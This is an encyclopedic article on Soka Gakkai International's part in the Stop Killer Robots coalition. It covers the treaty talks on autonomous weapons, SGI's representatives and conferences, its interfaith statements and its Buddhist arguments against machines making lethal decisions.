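# Soka Gakkai International in the Stop Killer Robots coalition

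## What are SGI and Stop Killer Robots, and when did SGI join?

Soka Gakkai International (SGI) is the international association of Soka Gakkai, a lay Buddhist organisation based in Tokyo. Since 2018 it has been a member of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. These weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. SGI came to the issue through its long campaign against nuclear weapons. Most of the evidence about its part in the coalition comes from SGI and the coalition themselves.

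### Soka Gakkai International

Soka Gakkai, whose name means "Value Creation Study Association", follows the teachings of Nichiren, a thirteenth-century Japanese Buddhist reformer. Japan's military government imprisoned its first president, Tsunesaburo Makiguchi, and his disciple Josei Toda. Makiguchi died in prison, and Toda rebuilt the organisation after the war. It had a few thousand members at the start of the 1950s and claimed millions of families in Japan by 2015, when *Komeito's Soka Gakkai Protesters and Supporters*, a scholarly article on its politics, was published. Soka Gakkai founded the political party Komeito in 1964. The two are separate entities, but Soka Gakkai's members have been the party's most dependable voters.

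Daisaku Ikeda, who followed Toda as president, founded SGI in 1975 to bring together Soka Gakkai's members around the world. SGI's own *Peace Activities Annual Report 2024* gives Soka Gakkai's worldwide membership as over 12 million. This figure covers the whole religious body, so it doesn't show how many people take part in disarmament work. SGI works with the United Nations as an NGO. It has held consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council since 1983, which gives it access to UN meetings, and it has an Office for UN Affairs in New York and Geneva.

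### The coalition and its aim

Representatives of seven NGOs met in New York on 19 October 2012 and formed Stop Killer Robots, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They launched it in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Several founders had worked for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. At the launch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, to be achieved through an international treaty and national laws.

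The founders argued that a machine lacks the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians in a confused battle, or to weigh the harm of an attack against its military purpose, as the laws of war require. They also argued that if a robot killed unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should answer for it. They worried that an arms race might follow once one country deployed such weapons, and that governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

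SGI joined when the coalition wanted a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, a position the coalition has since gradually changed. In September 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) argued for prohibitions together with "positive obligations", meaning duties on states to keep weapons under control. But a month later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) still told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was working "to preemptively ban" these weapons. In February 2021, SGI was also still calling for a pre-emptive ban, jointly with two Christian organisations, according to its own report (2021). By September 2021, Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021) required NGOs that wanted to join to endorse a treaty "prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons".

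Campaigners now call for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and regulate the rest to ensure meaningful human control. By this they mean that a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The regulations would cover systems just short of full autonomy, which the earlier proposal to ban "fully" autonomous weapons did not address.

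The coalition has grown since SGI joined. It had 100 member organisations in 54 countries at the end of 2018 and 301 in 76 countries at the end of 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025). In 2025 it began operating as an independent Swiss association with a secretariat in Geneva. Until then, Mines Action Canada, one of its members, had managed its money and staff. The coalition also widened its work that year to include AI systems that help armed forces choose targets, while keeping the treaty as its main objective.

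### The talks in Geneva

Most of the coalition's diplomatic work has focused on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A protocol agreed in 1995 pre-emptively banned blinding lasers, and the coalition had that precedent in mind. States began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the name used in the talks) under the CCW in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work.

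The GGE is open to every interested state, UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and registered NGOs. Eighty-four states took part in its April 2018 meeting, according to the coalition's *Report on Activities* by Mary Wareham (2018), who was then its coordinator. NGOs have a lower standing than states. The coalition could hold briefings alongside the meeting and lobby delegates, but the CCW did not accept working papers from NGOs and only linked to the coalition's briefing note on its website. The GGE can only make recommendations, and the states that have joined the CCW then decide at their own meeting what the group should do next.

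Both bodies decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal however many others support it. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a majority of states wanted a legally binding instrument in August 2018, but the GGE could agree only to keep exploring "options". The size of that majority depends on how states are counted. In May 2018 the coalition had listed only 32 states individually as wanting new law, but the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of African states had also asked for it collectively. The opposition was small but powerful. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had explicitly rejected negotiations in April.

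That November, in its *Statement on the Way Forward*, the coalition asked for at least four weeks of talks in 2019 and a new CCW protocol by 2020. The states agreed only to keep talking. Wareham called consensus the convention's "fundamental weakness" in the coalition's *Report on Activities 2018*. SGI joined when the coalition was growing fast and its diplomacy had stalled.

Support for a treaty has since grown, but the rule has not changed. Brazil told the GGE in September 2025, on behalf of 42 states, that they were ready to move towards negotiations, and by March 2026 the number had reached 70, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a statement issued ahead of the CCW's review conference that November. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2025, 164 countries voted there for a resolution on autonomous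 weapons, but it only urged the CCW's members to finish preparing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

### From nuclear weapons to autonomous weapons

SGI traces its disarmament work to a speech Toda gave to 50,000 young people in Yokohama in September 1957. Toda condemned nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity's right to live and an expression of the bleakest side of the human heart, and he asked the youth of Soka Gakkai to work to abolish them. On its *Disarmament* page, SGI extends this reasoning to killer robots, arguing that both kinds of weapon rest on a "radical negation of others", a denial of their humanity and of their equal right to happiness and life. The argument is more about the attitude behind a weapon than its destructive power.

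SGI also organised around the speech's fiftieth anniversary, beginning an international campaign, the People's Decade for Nuclear Abolition, in September 2007, according to *核兵器のない世界へ* (Towards a World without Nuclear Weapons), a lecture by Kawai, an official of Soka Gakkai's peace committee. SGI became a partner organisation of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition of NGOs that campaigned for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017. So it already had experience of working in a large coalition for a treaty that the most heavily armed states opposed. Nuclear weapons remained the larger part of its disarmament work. In its report to the UN on its disarmament education between June 2020 and May 2022, SGI gave the nuclear ban treaty as the particular focus and autonomous weapons as a further subject (Soka Gakkai International, 2022).

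Ikeda had spoken about robotic weapons in 2014, the year of the first CCW meeting on them, in a published dialogue with the peace scholar Kevin Clements. He warned that such weapons, once ordered to attack, would go on killing "with no possibility of pangs of conscience or remorse". He said that, like nuclear weapons, they followed a logic of annihilating the enemy without distinguishing civilians from combatants. He wanted an international framework established soon to prohibit their development and deployment. This was close to what the coalition, which SGI joined four years later, was asking for. He returned to the subject in his 2019 annual peace proposal, shortly after SGI had joined.

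In its July 2026 statement, SGI quoted the 2014 passage as the origin of its concern. This account is plausible, but SGI wrote it afterwards, and it does not explain why the organisation joined in 2018 rather than 2014. Working contacts may have contributed. On 16 October 2018, SGI, the World Council of Churches, Pax Christi International and the Dutch peace organisation PAX led a group of faith organisations in presenting a joint statement on nuclear abolition at UN headquarters in New York, according to *Faith communities issue joint interfaith statement*, a release carried by Religion News Service. PAX co-founded the killer robots coalition and sat on its steering committee. The statement was addressed to the same General Assembly committee that the coalition addressed two days later. SGI therefore knew at least one of the coalition's leading members well by the autumn of 2018, though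 there is no direct evidence that PAX recruited it.

### The date of joining

SGI joined Stop Killer Robots in 2018, according to its disarmament page, its 2026 statement, and a 2022 press release, *SGI Buddhist Network supports launch of 'Immoral Code' film*. None of them includes the month.

The coalition's membership figures help narrow down when SGI joined. The coalition had 76 member organisations in August 2018, 85 on 18 October, 87 on 22 November and 100 at the end of the year. A reposted membership list dated October 2018 includes 86 organisations, but not SGI. If the list was complete and SGI is right that it joined in 2018, it joined in the last weeks of that year. It would be one of the fourteen organisations that took the total from 86 to 100, thirteen of which joined after 22 November.

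This evidence is not conclusive. Staff may add a new member to a list some time after approving it. The coalition's counts were also somewhat unreliable. Between 18 October and 22 November, the number of organisations rose by two while the number of countries rose from 41 to 49, which two new members could hardly explain. Perhaps someone updated one figure before the other. Late 2018 is therefore the most likely date, but the year itself is based on SGI's own statement.

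Two smaller pieces of evidence fit that date without proving it. Nobody from SGI was in the coalition's delegation to the GGE in April 2018, but the delegation represented only fifteen organisations, so most members were absent. The coalition's report on 2018, which also covers events in March 2019, has a photograph of the campaigner Hayley Ramsay-Jones. SGI identified her in 2022 as the director of its Geneva liaison office, but the photograph's caption gives neither her organisation nor a date.

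### What membership involves

Any NGO may apply to join Stop Killer Robots, which charges no fee. Under the 2021 procedures, the applicant fills in a short form, endorses the goal of a treaty and accepts a membership agreement and a code of conduct. Staff check the application and may ask for more documents, and the steering committee then approves or refuses it. Staff add each new member to the coalition's website and internal mailing list, announce it to the other members and put it in touch with those in its country or region. SGI joined before these procedures appeared, so it may have gone through different steps. The 2013 terms were looser, and the coalition was open to groups that supported a ban and were willing to help bring it about.

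A member commits to working for the treaty, but the procedures set no minimum amount of work or money. It can resign at any time by email. The steering committee can expel it for obstructing the campaign, misusing the coalition's name, or fundamentally changing its position on autonomous weapons. An organisation can therefore remain a member in good standing while doing very little, so SGI's membership since 2018 does not show how active it has been.

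In its 2022 press release, SGI called itself an "international member". The phrase most likely reflects how Stop Killer Robots arranges its public list of members: international organisations, then regional ones, then national ones by country, and finally academic partners. The membership procedures do not give international organisations more say than national ones.

The coalition's steering committee, a small group of member organisations, sets its strategy, guides its policy and oversees membership, small grants and staffing. Organisations that want to join the committee must have time and expertise to contribute. The committee had eleven members in October 2018, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, PAX and one Japanese organisation, the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan. By the end of 2025 it had nine. SGI was not on the committee in 2018, 2020 or 2025.

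## Who has represented SGI, and from which offices?

SGI has relied on a few staff members for its work on autonomous weapons. Hayley Ramsay-Jones, who directs its Geneva office, has done most of the specialist work. Hayato Yamashita, a programme coordinator, read SGI's statements at conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Austria. Hiro Sakurai and Anna Ikeda work in the New York office, and Sanya Rajpal spoke for SGI in Vienna in 2024.

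### The offices in New York and Geneva

The director of the SGI Office for UN Affairs is based in New York, at 777 United Nations Plaza, and the office also has a Geneva Liaison Office. SGI's *Contact Us* page listed six staff in June 2026, three in each city. Anna Ikeda in New York and Ramsay-Jones in Geneva handled disarmament, while colleagues covered gender equality, human rights education and climate change.

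It is unclear when either office opened. SGI's *Our History* gives the year SGI gained its UN status but no date for the offices. Both existed by 2019, when an SGI report mentioned them. A photograph on SGI's *About Us* page shows Ramsay-Jones introducing a statement by faith communities at a nuclear meeting in Geneva in 2018, so she was already representing SGI there in the year it joined the coalition.

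SGI has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, so it can send observers to the public meetings of the council and its commissions. NGOs with this status can also get passes to UN buildings. They can submit written statements and ask to speak, under rules that vary with their category, but they cannot vote.

Consultative status helps SGI maintain a permanent presence at the UN, but it does not guarantee a chance to speak about weapons. The council deals with economic and social questions, and disarmament meetings set their own terms for NGOs. For the General Assembly's May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons, for example, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, required NGOs to apply for accreditation or registration by 30 April.

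The two offices are in the cities where the talks take place. The GGE meets in Geneva, and the General Assembly and its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, meet in New York. SGI belongs to the NGO disarmament committees in both cities, according to UIA's yearbook entry *Soka Gakkai International (SGI)*.

The division between offices is not strict in practice. SGI followed the First Committee online in 2024, despite having an office nearby, and Ramsay-Jones joined a coalition action in London that autumn. Staff from outside the UN office also travel to meetings. Tomohiko Aishima, SGI's executive director for peace and global issues, spoke at the opening of an exhibition in New York in October 2023, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Launch of Exhibition on Digital Dehumanization* (2023). Yamashita's title also placed him in Peace and Global Issues, which appears to be part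 of the Tokyo headquarters.

### The representatives

Ramsay-Jones was director of the Geneva Liaison Office by May 2022 and still held the post in June 2026. She also represented the coalition's working group on intersectionality, the idea that race, gender, class and other identities combine to produce distinct forms of disadvantage. Much of her work concerns bias in AI. In February 2025 she took part in an expert workshop on bias in military AI and compliance with the laws of war, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Peace Activities Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute organised the workshop with support from the German government and used the discussions in a later publication.

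Anna Ikeda is SGI's programme coordinator for disarmament and one of its representatives to the UN. A profile by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network describes her as a campaigner for both ICAN and Stop Killer Robots. She grew up mainly in Osaka, studied at Soka University of America and took a master's degree in human rights at the University of Denver. She told the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation that her interest in nuclear weapons began in her twenties, when SGI-USA asked her to help lead a campaign on university campuses.

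Autonomous weapons are part of her job, but most of her documented public work is about nuclear weapons. When the foundation asked what she was working on, she described the nuclear ban treaty, disarmament education and interfaith statements. At a UN side event in May 2025, she spoke about persuading nuclear-armed states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. She may do more on autonomous weapons in private meetings with diplomats, of which there is little public record.

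Sakurai directs the whole Office for UN Affairs. He was also the contact for Soka Gakkai International's July 2026 press release, *SGI Buddhists call for early regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. His role seems mainly managerial, as SGI's accounts of the main conferences name other people as its speakers.

Yamashita was programme coordinator for Peace and Global Issues from at least February 2023 to April 2024. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Buddhist Group Amplifies Voices of Youth, Faith Communities and Victims* (2022) describes Rajpal as "of SGI-UK" in June 2022. By April 2024, Rajpal had joined the Office for UN Affairs. Neither was on that office's staff list in June 2026. Yamashita worked in a different department, so his absence is little evidence that he had left, but Rajpal had probably left the office or changed roles.

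### Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago, 2023

In February 2023 Yamashita went to San José, Costa Rica, for two meetings in the same week. The first, from 20 to 22 February, was the coalition's fourth global meeting and its first in person since the Covid-19 pandemic began. Sixty-eight campaigners from 29 countries attended, according to Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Participates in Seminal Conferences on Autonomous Weapons Systems in Costa Rica* (2023). The theme was "digital dehumanisation", the coalition's term for reducing people to data that machines use to make decisions about them. Yamashita described SGI's work with schools and film screenings and argued for educating younger people about autonomous weapons.

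The Costa Rican government then hosted a conference for Latin American and Caribbean states on 23 and 24 February. Yamashita and other NGO representatives spoke on the second day. He called for a treaty and said that people could still refuse to let machines decide who lives and who dies. The conference closed with a call from 33 states for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations.

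It is hard to credit the NGOs' speeches with that result, because Costa Rica, the host, was already pursuing the outcome SGI wanted before Yamashita spoke. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that the country's vice minister, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, had already told the campaigners that his government wanted to move "right now".

SGI had a larger part in the next regional conference, in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) names SGI as an organiser, alongside Stop Killer Robots, Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general's office and the security agency of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM). In *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech to the conference, Orr (2023), a regional director of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), thanked all four for convening it. The Trinidad and Tobago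 Guardian also reported that SGI worked with the government and the CARICOM agency. None of these accounts explains how the organisers divided the costs or the work.

Ramsay-Jones spoke at a session on intersectional perspectives, and Yamashita read a statement calling for treaty negotiations to start urgently. On the second day, the conference produced a declaration calling for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument, according to CARICOM (2023). The conference is the clearest case of SGI helping to organise an intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons. At other meetings, it mostly attended or spoke.

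### Vienna, April 2024

Yamashita and Rajpal took part in two events in Vienna in April 2024, according to Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Participates at 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). The first was a forum for NGOs on 28 April, run by Stop Killer Robots, PAX and the Austrian Red Cross. The second was the Austrian government's conference on autonomous weapons on 29 and 30 April, which more than 140 states attended.

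Rajpal spoke on a panel at the forum. She argued that AI and autonomous weapons cannot apply ethics or morality to a decision, and that states should therefore forbid them from making life-and-death judgements. One SGI account gives the panel's subject as technology development and gaps in regulation, while another, Soka Gakkai International's *SGI at 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), gives it as digital dehumanisation and human rights. The other panellists included Peter Asaro, the coalition's vice chair, and Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt.

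Yamashita presented Daisaku Ikeda's idea of an "ethical disconnect" at a workshop for faith groups. SGI's report on the workshop explains this as the distance between those who direct an attack and those it targets. Ikeda was more precise in his 2019 peace proposal, which SGI quoted in its July 2026 statement. He called that distance a "physical disconnect" and noted that drone strikes already involved it. The ethical disconnect goes further, because the person who starts an attack has no part in the combat. The distinction matters because an objection to distance alone would also apply to drones flown by human pilots.

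On 30 April Yamashita delivered SGI's statement to the main conference. He said that technology should serve the prosperity of all humanity, that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and that states should agree on a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomy in weapons. The coalition held the same position by then. Austria closed the conference with a chair's summary that affirmed a "strong commitment" to work for a legal instrument and urged states to send their views to the UN Secretary-General.

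### Speaking in Geneva and New York

Members of Stop Killer Robots can speak at UN meetings in their own name, under each meeting's rules, or let the coalition speak for them. Bonnie Docherty addressed the GGE for Human Rights Watch on 1 September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Lauren Barnard delivered a statement there that March for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A joint statement shows governments a common position but not what each member contributed.

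SGI seems to have relied on joint statements at the GGE. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), which covers that year's three sessions, lists repeated statements by the coalition and separate ones by Amnesty International and Mines Action Canada, but none by SGI. The coalition's interfaith group delivered a statement to the GGE in May 2023, and Soka Gakkai International's *Stopping Killer Robots* page lists it among SGI's joint statements with other faith groups. SGI may have spoken alone in another year, but there is no clear evidence of this.

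The pattern was similar at the General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, the consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended (Human Rights Watch, 2025). UNODA posted statements from the coalition and several other NGOs, including Amnesty International, Article 36 and Privacy International, but none from SGI. It may not have posted a statement for everyone who spoke.

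SGI's account of those consultations focuses on the briefings that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots held beforehand for diplomats from the Pacific islands, South-East Asia and the Caribbean. SGI says it spoke at the briefings and held separate discussions with state representatives, mainly about bias in AI and what it would mean for the use of force. A photograph shows Ramsay-Jones at one of the briefings in New York. This kind of help may be more useful to small delegations without their own specialists than another speech at the consultations.

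That autumn the coalition again spoke for its members at the First Committee, through Yanitra Kumaraguru (Stop Killer Robots, *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, 2025). SGI endorsed joint NGO statements on subjects including disability rights, gender and emerging technologies, according to its *Building Hope in Difficult Times* (2025). It also worked with the coalition to support the autonomous weapons resolution. The committee adopted the resolution by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions, and the full Assembly voted in December.

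The committee had given the previous year's resolution 161 votes. SGI still saw progress, because some states had moved from abstaining to voting in favour and the number of co-sponsors had risen from 26 to 31. In its annual report, SGI says it "supported" the adoption. That is fair, but there is no evidence of how many votes, if any, its lobbying changed.

### The 2025 submission on military AI

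SGI submitted its own written views to the UN in 2025, after the General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to report on AI in the military domain. That subject is wider than autonomous weapons and also covers surveillance, logistics and software that advises commanders. In its three-page *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, SGI raises four concerns and asks states to judge military uses of AI by whether they respect human dignity.

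The first is accountability. If an AI system picks the wrong target, the cause could be its training data, its algorithm or the way a force used it in the field. SGI argues that it is difficult to decide who is responsible if nobody can see how the system reached its result. The Geneva Conventions and similar treaties predate the widespread use of AI in war, and SGI says there is still no consistent approach to accountability.

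SGI also says that armed forces increasingly see an advantage in deciding and acting faster than an opponent. But acting quickly leaves commanders less time to analyse the situation, and leaves two sides reacting to each other less chance to negotiate before a confrontation grows. Faster decisions also leave less room for meaningful human control, which SGI considers essential for obeying the laws of war.

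The third concern is bias, which can come from historical patterns in the data, how the data is processed, how the algorithm is designed, or how people use the finished system. SGI warns that the consequences could be deadly for some groups and that marginalised people would suffer most from digital dehumanisation. It adds that collecting the large amounts of data these systems need can violate privacy.

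SGI warns that states could enter an arms race for fear of falling behind, and that without regulation autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals. It also argues that military and civilian AI are inseparable, so failing to regulate one could affect policing, border control, housing and health care.

The paper covers problems better than remedies. It calls for transparency, accountability and regulation in general terms, but does not propose a treaty or specify which systems to prohibit or where states should negotiate. It also cites no studies or incidents, so it is more a statement of principle than a technical contribution. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, a separate paper for the same report, called for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. SGI may have left that demand to the coalition.

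The main text of the Secretary-General's June 2025 report summarised states' submissions, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). SGI's paper therefore probably had little direct influence on the report.

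## What has SGI argued and done with other faith groups?

SGI has worked on autonomous weapons mainly with Christian organisations, especially the World Council of Churches (WCC), a fellowship of 352 churches in more than 120 countries. SGI and the WCC issued a joint statement with a Catholic group in 2021 and spoke at an interfaith meeting in Geneva in 2024. SGI set out its own case most fully in July 2026, giving Buddhist reasons for demands that Christian and secular campaigners also make. The states that met in Geneva that November did not agree to those demands.

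### Members and allies

The World Council of Churches (WCC) has belonged to Stop Killer Robots since 2019, according to its *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), so it joined after SGI. But before SGI became a member, the WCC was already asking religious leaders to sign an interfaith declaration for a "comprehensive, pre-emptive ban", according to its *Religious leaders urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons*. The declaration came from PAX and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International. In November 2019 the WCC's executive committee called on its member churches to press their governments for a ban, and in 2021 the WCC published a campaign guide for them.

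Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* page lists other religious members, including local and national groups such as Pax Christi Northern California, two Quaker bodies in Australia and Canadian Unitarians for Social Justice.

Some religious bodies support the cause from outside the coalition. The Holy See takes part in the CCW as a state, so it could not join a coalition of NGOs. It submitted a position paper to the November 2026 conference, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Bahá'í International Community, which represents the Bahá'í faith at the UN, has spoken alongside SGI and the WCC, but there is no clear evidence that it belongs to the coalition.

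### The 2021 statement

On 4 February 2021, the first International Day of Human Fraternity, SGI, the WCC and Pax Christi Northern California issued "A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity". They said that all their traditions believe in the "inalienable dignity of the human person" and the worth of human life, so believers must closely watch any technology that comes between a person and the use of lethal force. They called for "an urgent and firm rejection" of fully autonomous weapons, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021).

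The groups also warned of practical dangers. Ekklesia (2021) reported their concern that these weapons would make international wars more likely and that people could use them for domestic terrorism, insurrection, policing and border control. The groups thought technology was developing faster than ethics and that governments therefore had to set firm limits on it. They asked all UN member states and "all people of goodwill" to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. They also wanted the pre-emptive ban that the coalition had sought since its launch.

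Their concern with policing and borders went beyond the scope of the CCW, where states were negotiating. The CCW governs weapons in armed conflict, so a new protocol there would not by itself stop police from using autonomous weapons.

Accounts differ on who led the work. In its report, the coalition says Pax Christi Northern California launched the statement in partnership with SGI and the WCC. SGI says on its page of interfaith statements that all three coordinated it. Both accounts could be true if the Californian group had the idea and the others helped write the statement and find supporters. In July 2026, SGI described its role more modestly, saying it had "joined the World Council of Churches and other religious groups" in issuing the statement.

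By the end of March 2021, 33 organisations had endorsed it. By 1 July, SGI's list had 38 names, including SGI and the WCC themselves. Most of the endorsers were Christian, and many were from the United States or Mexico. The Buddhist Council of New York and the Muslim Peace Fellowship also signed, as did a few groups that were not obviously religious, such as the Somali Human Rights Association. The total is a poor measure of support because the WCC, which has 352 member churches, counts the same as St Columba's, a single Episcopal parish.

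### The 2023 statement to the GGE

The coalition's interfaith group addressed the GGE in May 2023. Its statement grew partly out of the coalition's meeting in Costa Rica that February, where members discussed digital dehumanisation, according to the World Council of Churches' *WCC joins other organizations in interfaith statement* (2023).

Fifteen Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations appealed to the CCW's members that month, probably in the same text. According to Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity*, the organisations asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that users cannot keep under meaningful human control.

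This demand was narrower than the one in 2021, because the faith groups now wanted to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon instead of every fully autonomous weapon. The coalition had already changed its policy in the same way, and the religious groups seem to have adopted its position and given their own reasons for it. The GGE's session ended without agreement on any legally binding controls, and Pax Christi International blamed a few states with the largest militaries.

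### The Geneva meeting of August 2024

On 27 August 2024 the World Council of Churches (WCC) hosted "An Interfaith Dialogue on Killer Robots" at the UN in Geneva, with the coalition's support. The 90-minute meeting was a side event to that week's session of the Group of Governmental Experts. About 40 people attended, according to SGI. Neither SGI nor the WCC says how many were diplomats.

Each speaker spoke from a religious tradition. Kolade Fadahunsi, a Methodist minister from Nigeria, cited the commandment against killing and asked who would carry the sin if a machine killed without human control. His question was a Christian form of the one the coalition's founders had raised about legal responsibility. Raza Shah Khan, who runs a peace organisation in Pakistan, said that autonomous weapons could not understand the value of life and called for a binding treaty. Simin Fahandej of the Bahá'í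 International Community asked how religious groups could go beyond supporting treaties and help build a moral framework for decisions about technology.

Hayley Ramsay-Jones, speaking for SGI, warned about algorithmic bias and explained the Buddhist idea that all life is interconnected. She said that "you cannot build true happiness on someone else's suffering." This principle gives Buddhists a reason to care about people affected by distant wars. But it counts against killing with a rifle as much as killing with a robot, so SGI needs a further argument to show why autonomous weapons in particular are wrong.

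### Ikeda's argument from conscience

Daisaku Ikeda made such an argument in his 2019 peace proposal, which distinguished between physical and ethical disconnect, as SGI later did in Vienna. A drone pilot still watches the target and can decide not to fire, but someone who launches a fully autonomous weapon may never see the person it kills.

Ikeda quoted Richard von Weizsäcker, a former president of Germany, to show what the ethical disconnect would destroy. Weizsäcker recalled that the men on both sides in the Second World War worried mainly about their own survival, and he supposed that the enemy was not so different from himself. Ikeda asked whether anyone could still hold back from an attack, even for a moment, because they recognized this likeness, and whether there would be room afterwards for the remorse that leads people to rebuild peaceful relations.

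The point about holding back is stronger, because a human attacker can hold back and a machine following its targeting rules cannot. The point about remorse is less certain. People can regret a war in which they never saw the enemy, and a commander who sent out an autonomous weapon might regret the deaths it caused. Ikeda's argument also applies to some older weapons, such as landmines, which explode with nobody present to reconsider. Many states have banned antipersonnel mines.

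### The statement of July 2026

SGI developed these ideas in a statement on 23 July 2026, four months before the CCW's review conference. Its Global Perspectives Committee, a group of SGI leaders from several continents, wrote the statement. The committee builds on the proposals of Ikeda, who died in 2023.

Soka Gakkai International (SGI) begins its moral case with the way autonomous weapons treat people as data. Such a weapon compares sensor readings with a stored description of a target and attacks if they match, without recognising a person as a person. SGI argues that this "digital erasure of humanity" makes killing seem trivial and so attacks the dignity of life. It adds that AI systems can produce false results, so a family could lose someone to a misidentification for which nobody was morally or legally accountable.

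SGI also argues that the laws of war rest partly on conscience, and that religions and cultures taught people to protect one another in war long before states wrote treaties. It says that if attacks became partly automatic, conscience would no longer restrain people in war, and it fears they would then lose the power to end one.

It illustrates this with a parable from the Dirghagama, a collection of early Buddhist scriptures. A king abandons the old laws that put his people's welfare first, and society slowly decays. Eventually people attack everyone they meet, as a hunter attacks a herd of deer, and human lives become very short. This age of the world is called the "kalpa of weapons". But some people refuse to take part and promise, "If you do not harm me, I will not harm you." When the survivors find one another they rejoice like a family, and their example gradually brings back compassion,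 peace and long life.

In the parable, peace returns because individuals can make a promise and keep it. SGI says that autonomous weapons would make such a promise meaningless. For example, two frightened soldiers might silently agree not to shoot each other, but a machine can't make that agreement unless someone has programmed it to recognise surrender or restraint. Governments could still order their machines to stop, so the parable doesn't show that autonomous weapons would prevent governments from making peace.

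SGI's main demand is a comprehensive ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which are designed to target people, as part of wider rules on autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed this ban to the GGE in March 2026, and the coalition backed it. The ban fits SGI's objection to treating people as data. The argument from conscience also applies to autonomous weapons that target tanks, because they kill the crew inside without anyone deciding whether to spare them. Under SGI's proposal, such weapons would be regulated by the rules on human control rather than banned.

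### What is specifically Buddhist?

The parable and the idea of interconnected life come from Buddhist teaching, which is also the basis of SGI's belief in the dignity of life. Other campaigners reach similar conclusions without drawing on Buddhism. SGI quotes Pope Leo XIV, who warned in his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI makes war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data". The appeal to conscience can also be secular. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, Illés Katona, a youth activist from the coalition's Hungarian network, said that people have a natural instinct towards peace even in war, and that machines would leave it out.

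Secular organisations put more weight on law and the protection of civilians. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to rapidly advancing military technology. Someone who rejects all religious beliefs could accept that argument and support the same treaty. SGI's Buddhism therefore does more to explain why its members should care than to determine what the treaty should contain.

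### The case for precision

States that are reluctant to regulate autonomous weapons often argue that more precise targeting can reduce civilian casualties. This is a serious objection because the campaigners also want to protect civilians. Human soldiers make mistakes when they are tired or afraid, and some kill out of anger, hatred or revenge. Ikeda worried that a machine cannot feel mercy, but it has none of these feelings either. Because it has no life to protect, its designers could make it wait until it was more certain of a target, even under fire. If such a weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same battle, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

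Russia and the United States also hold that existing law is sufficient. The requirements to spare civilians and to weigh the likely harm of an attack already apply to every weapon. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon that cannot meet these requirements is breaking the law, so on this view a new treaty would add little and might outlaw systems that later turned out to be safer than soldiers.

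SGI answers the argument about precision by asking whether such weapons would still be acceptable if other states also developed them and used them against one's own people. SGI takes this change of perspective from Ikeda's 2015 peace proposal, in which he observed that people who would never accept prejudiced violence against their own families often excuse it against others.

The question tests whether a government is consistent, but it does not refute the claim about precision. A government could reply, without making an exception for its own side, that if an enemy is going to attack its cities anyway, it would rather the enemy used the weapon that kills the fewest civilians.

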